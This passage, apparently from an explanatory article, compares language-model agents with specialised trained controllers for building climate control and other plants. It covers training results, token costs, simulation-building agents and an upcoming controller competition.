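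Shioda and colleagues also tried to train gpt-oss-20b, a smaller language model that a building's owner could run on site. For each state, the model proposed several actions, and the simulator calculated how well the rest of the day would go after each. Training then made the better actions more likely. After 200 rounds, the model controlled the building no better than before. It could not reliably predict how temperature and carbon dioxide would respond to its commands, so it seldom proposed actions worth reinforcing. The same approach had worked on a simpler problem, scheduling the storage of heat or cold, where a language model came within 0.7 per cent of the best possible result.

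Cost and speed also favour specialised controllers. Kaushik and colleagues' language-model agents used about 24 million tokens to manage one 241-day growing season, or roughly 100,000 a day, which a farmer might accept. A chiller agent that used that many tokens for each of its 300 daily decisions would use 30 million a day, while a small trained network needs a tiny fraction of the computing. A large language model would be far too slow to control a tokamak's magnets.

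The general model needs little preparation, and engineers can take advantage of that without letting it run the plant. Luo and colleagues had no simulator of their sites, and the work of building one is hard to justify for an older building. Neubauer and colleagues describe a system of four language-model agents that cut the time an expert needs to write a building simulation from four hours to nine minutes. A specialised controller could then practise in the simulation. It would learn about people from the language model only through what the model had written into the simulation, such as when occupants arrive and leave.

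Goldfeder and colleagues hope their competition will help show whether specialised or general models transfer better to new buildings. The final deadline is in January 2027, and the organisers plan to try the winning entries in real buildings afterwards. The rules favour specialised models, because entries must run without a network connection and may take at most ten times as long as a simple on-off controller. This excludes large language models that run on a company's servers.
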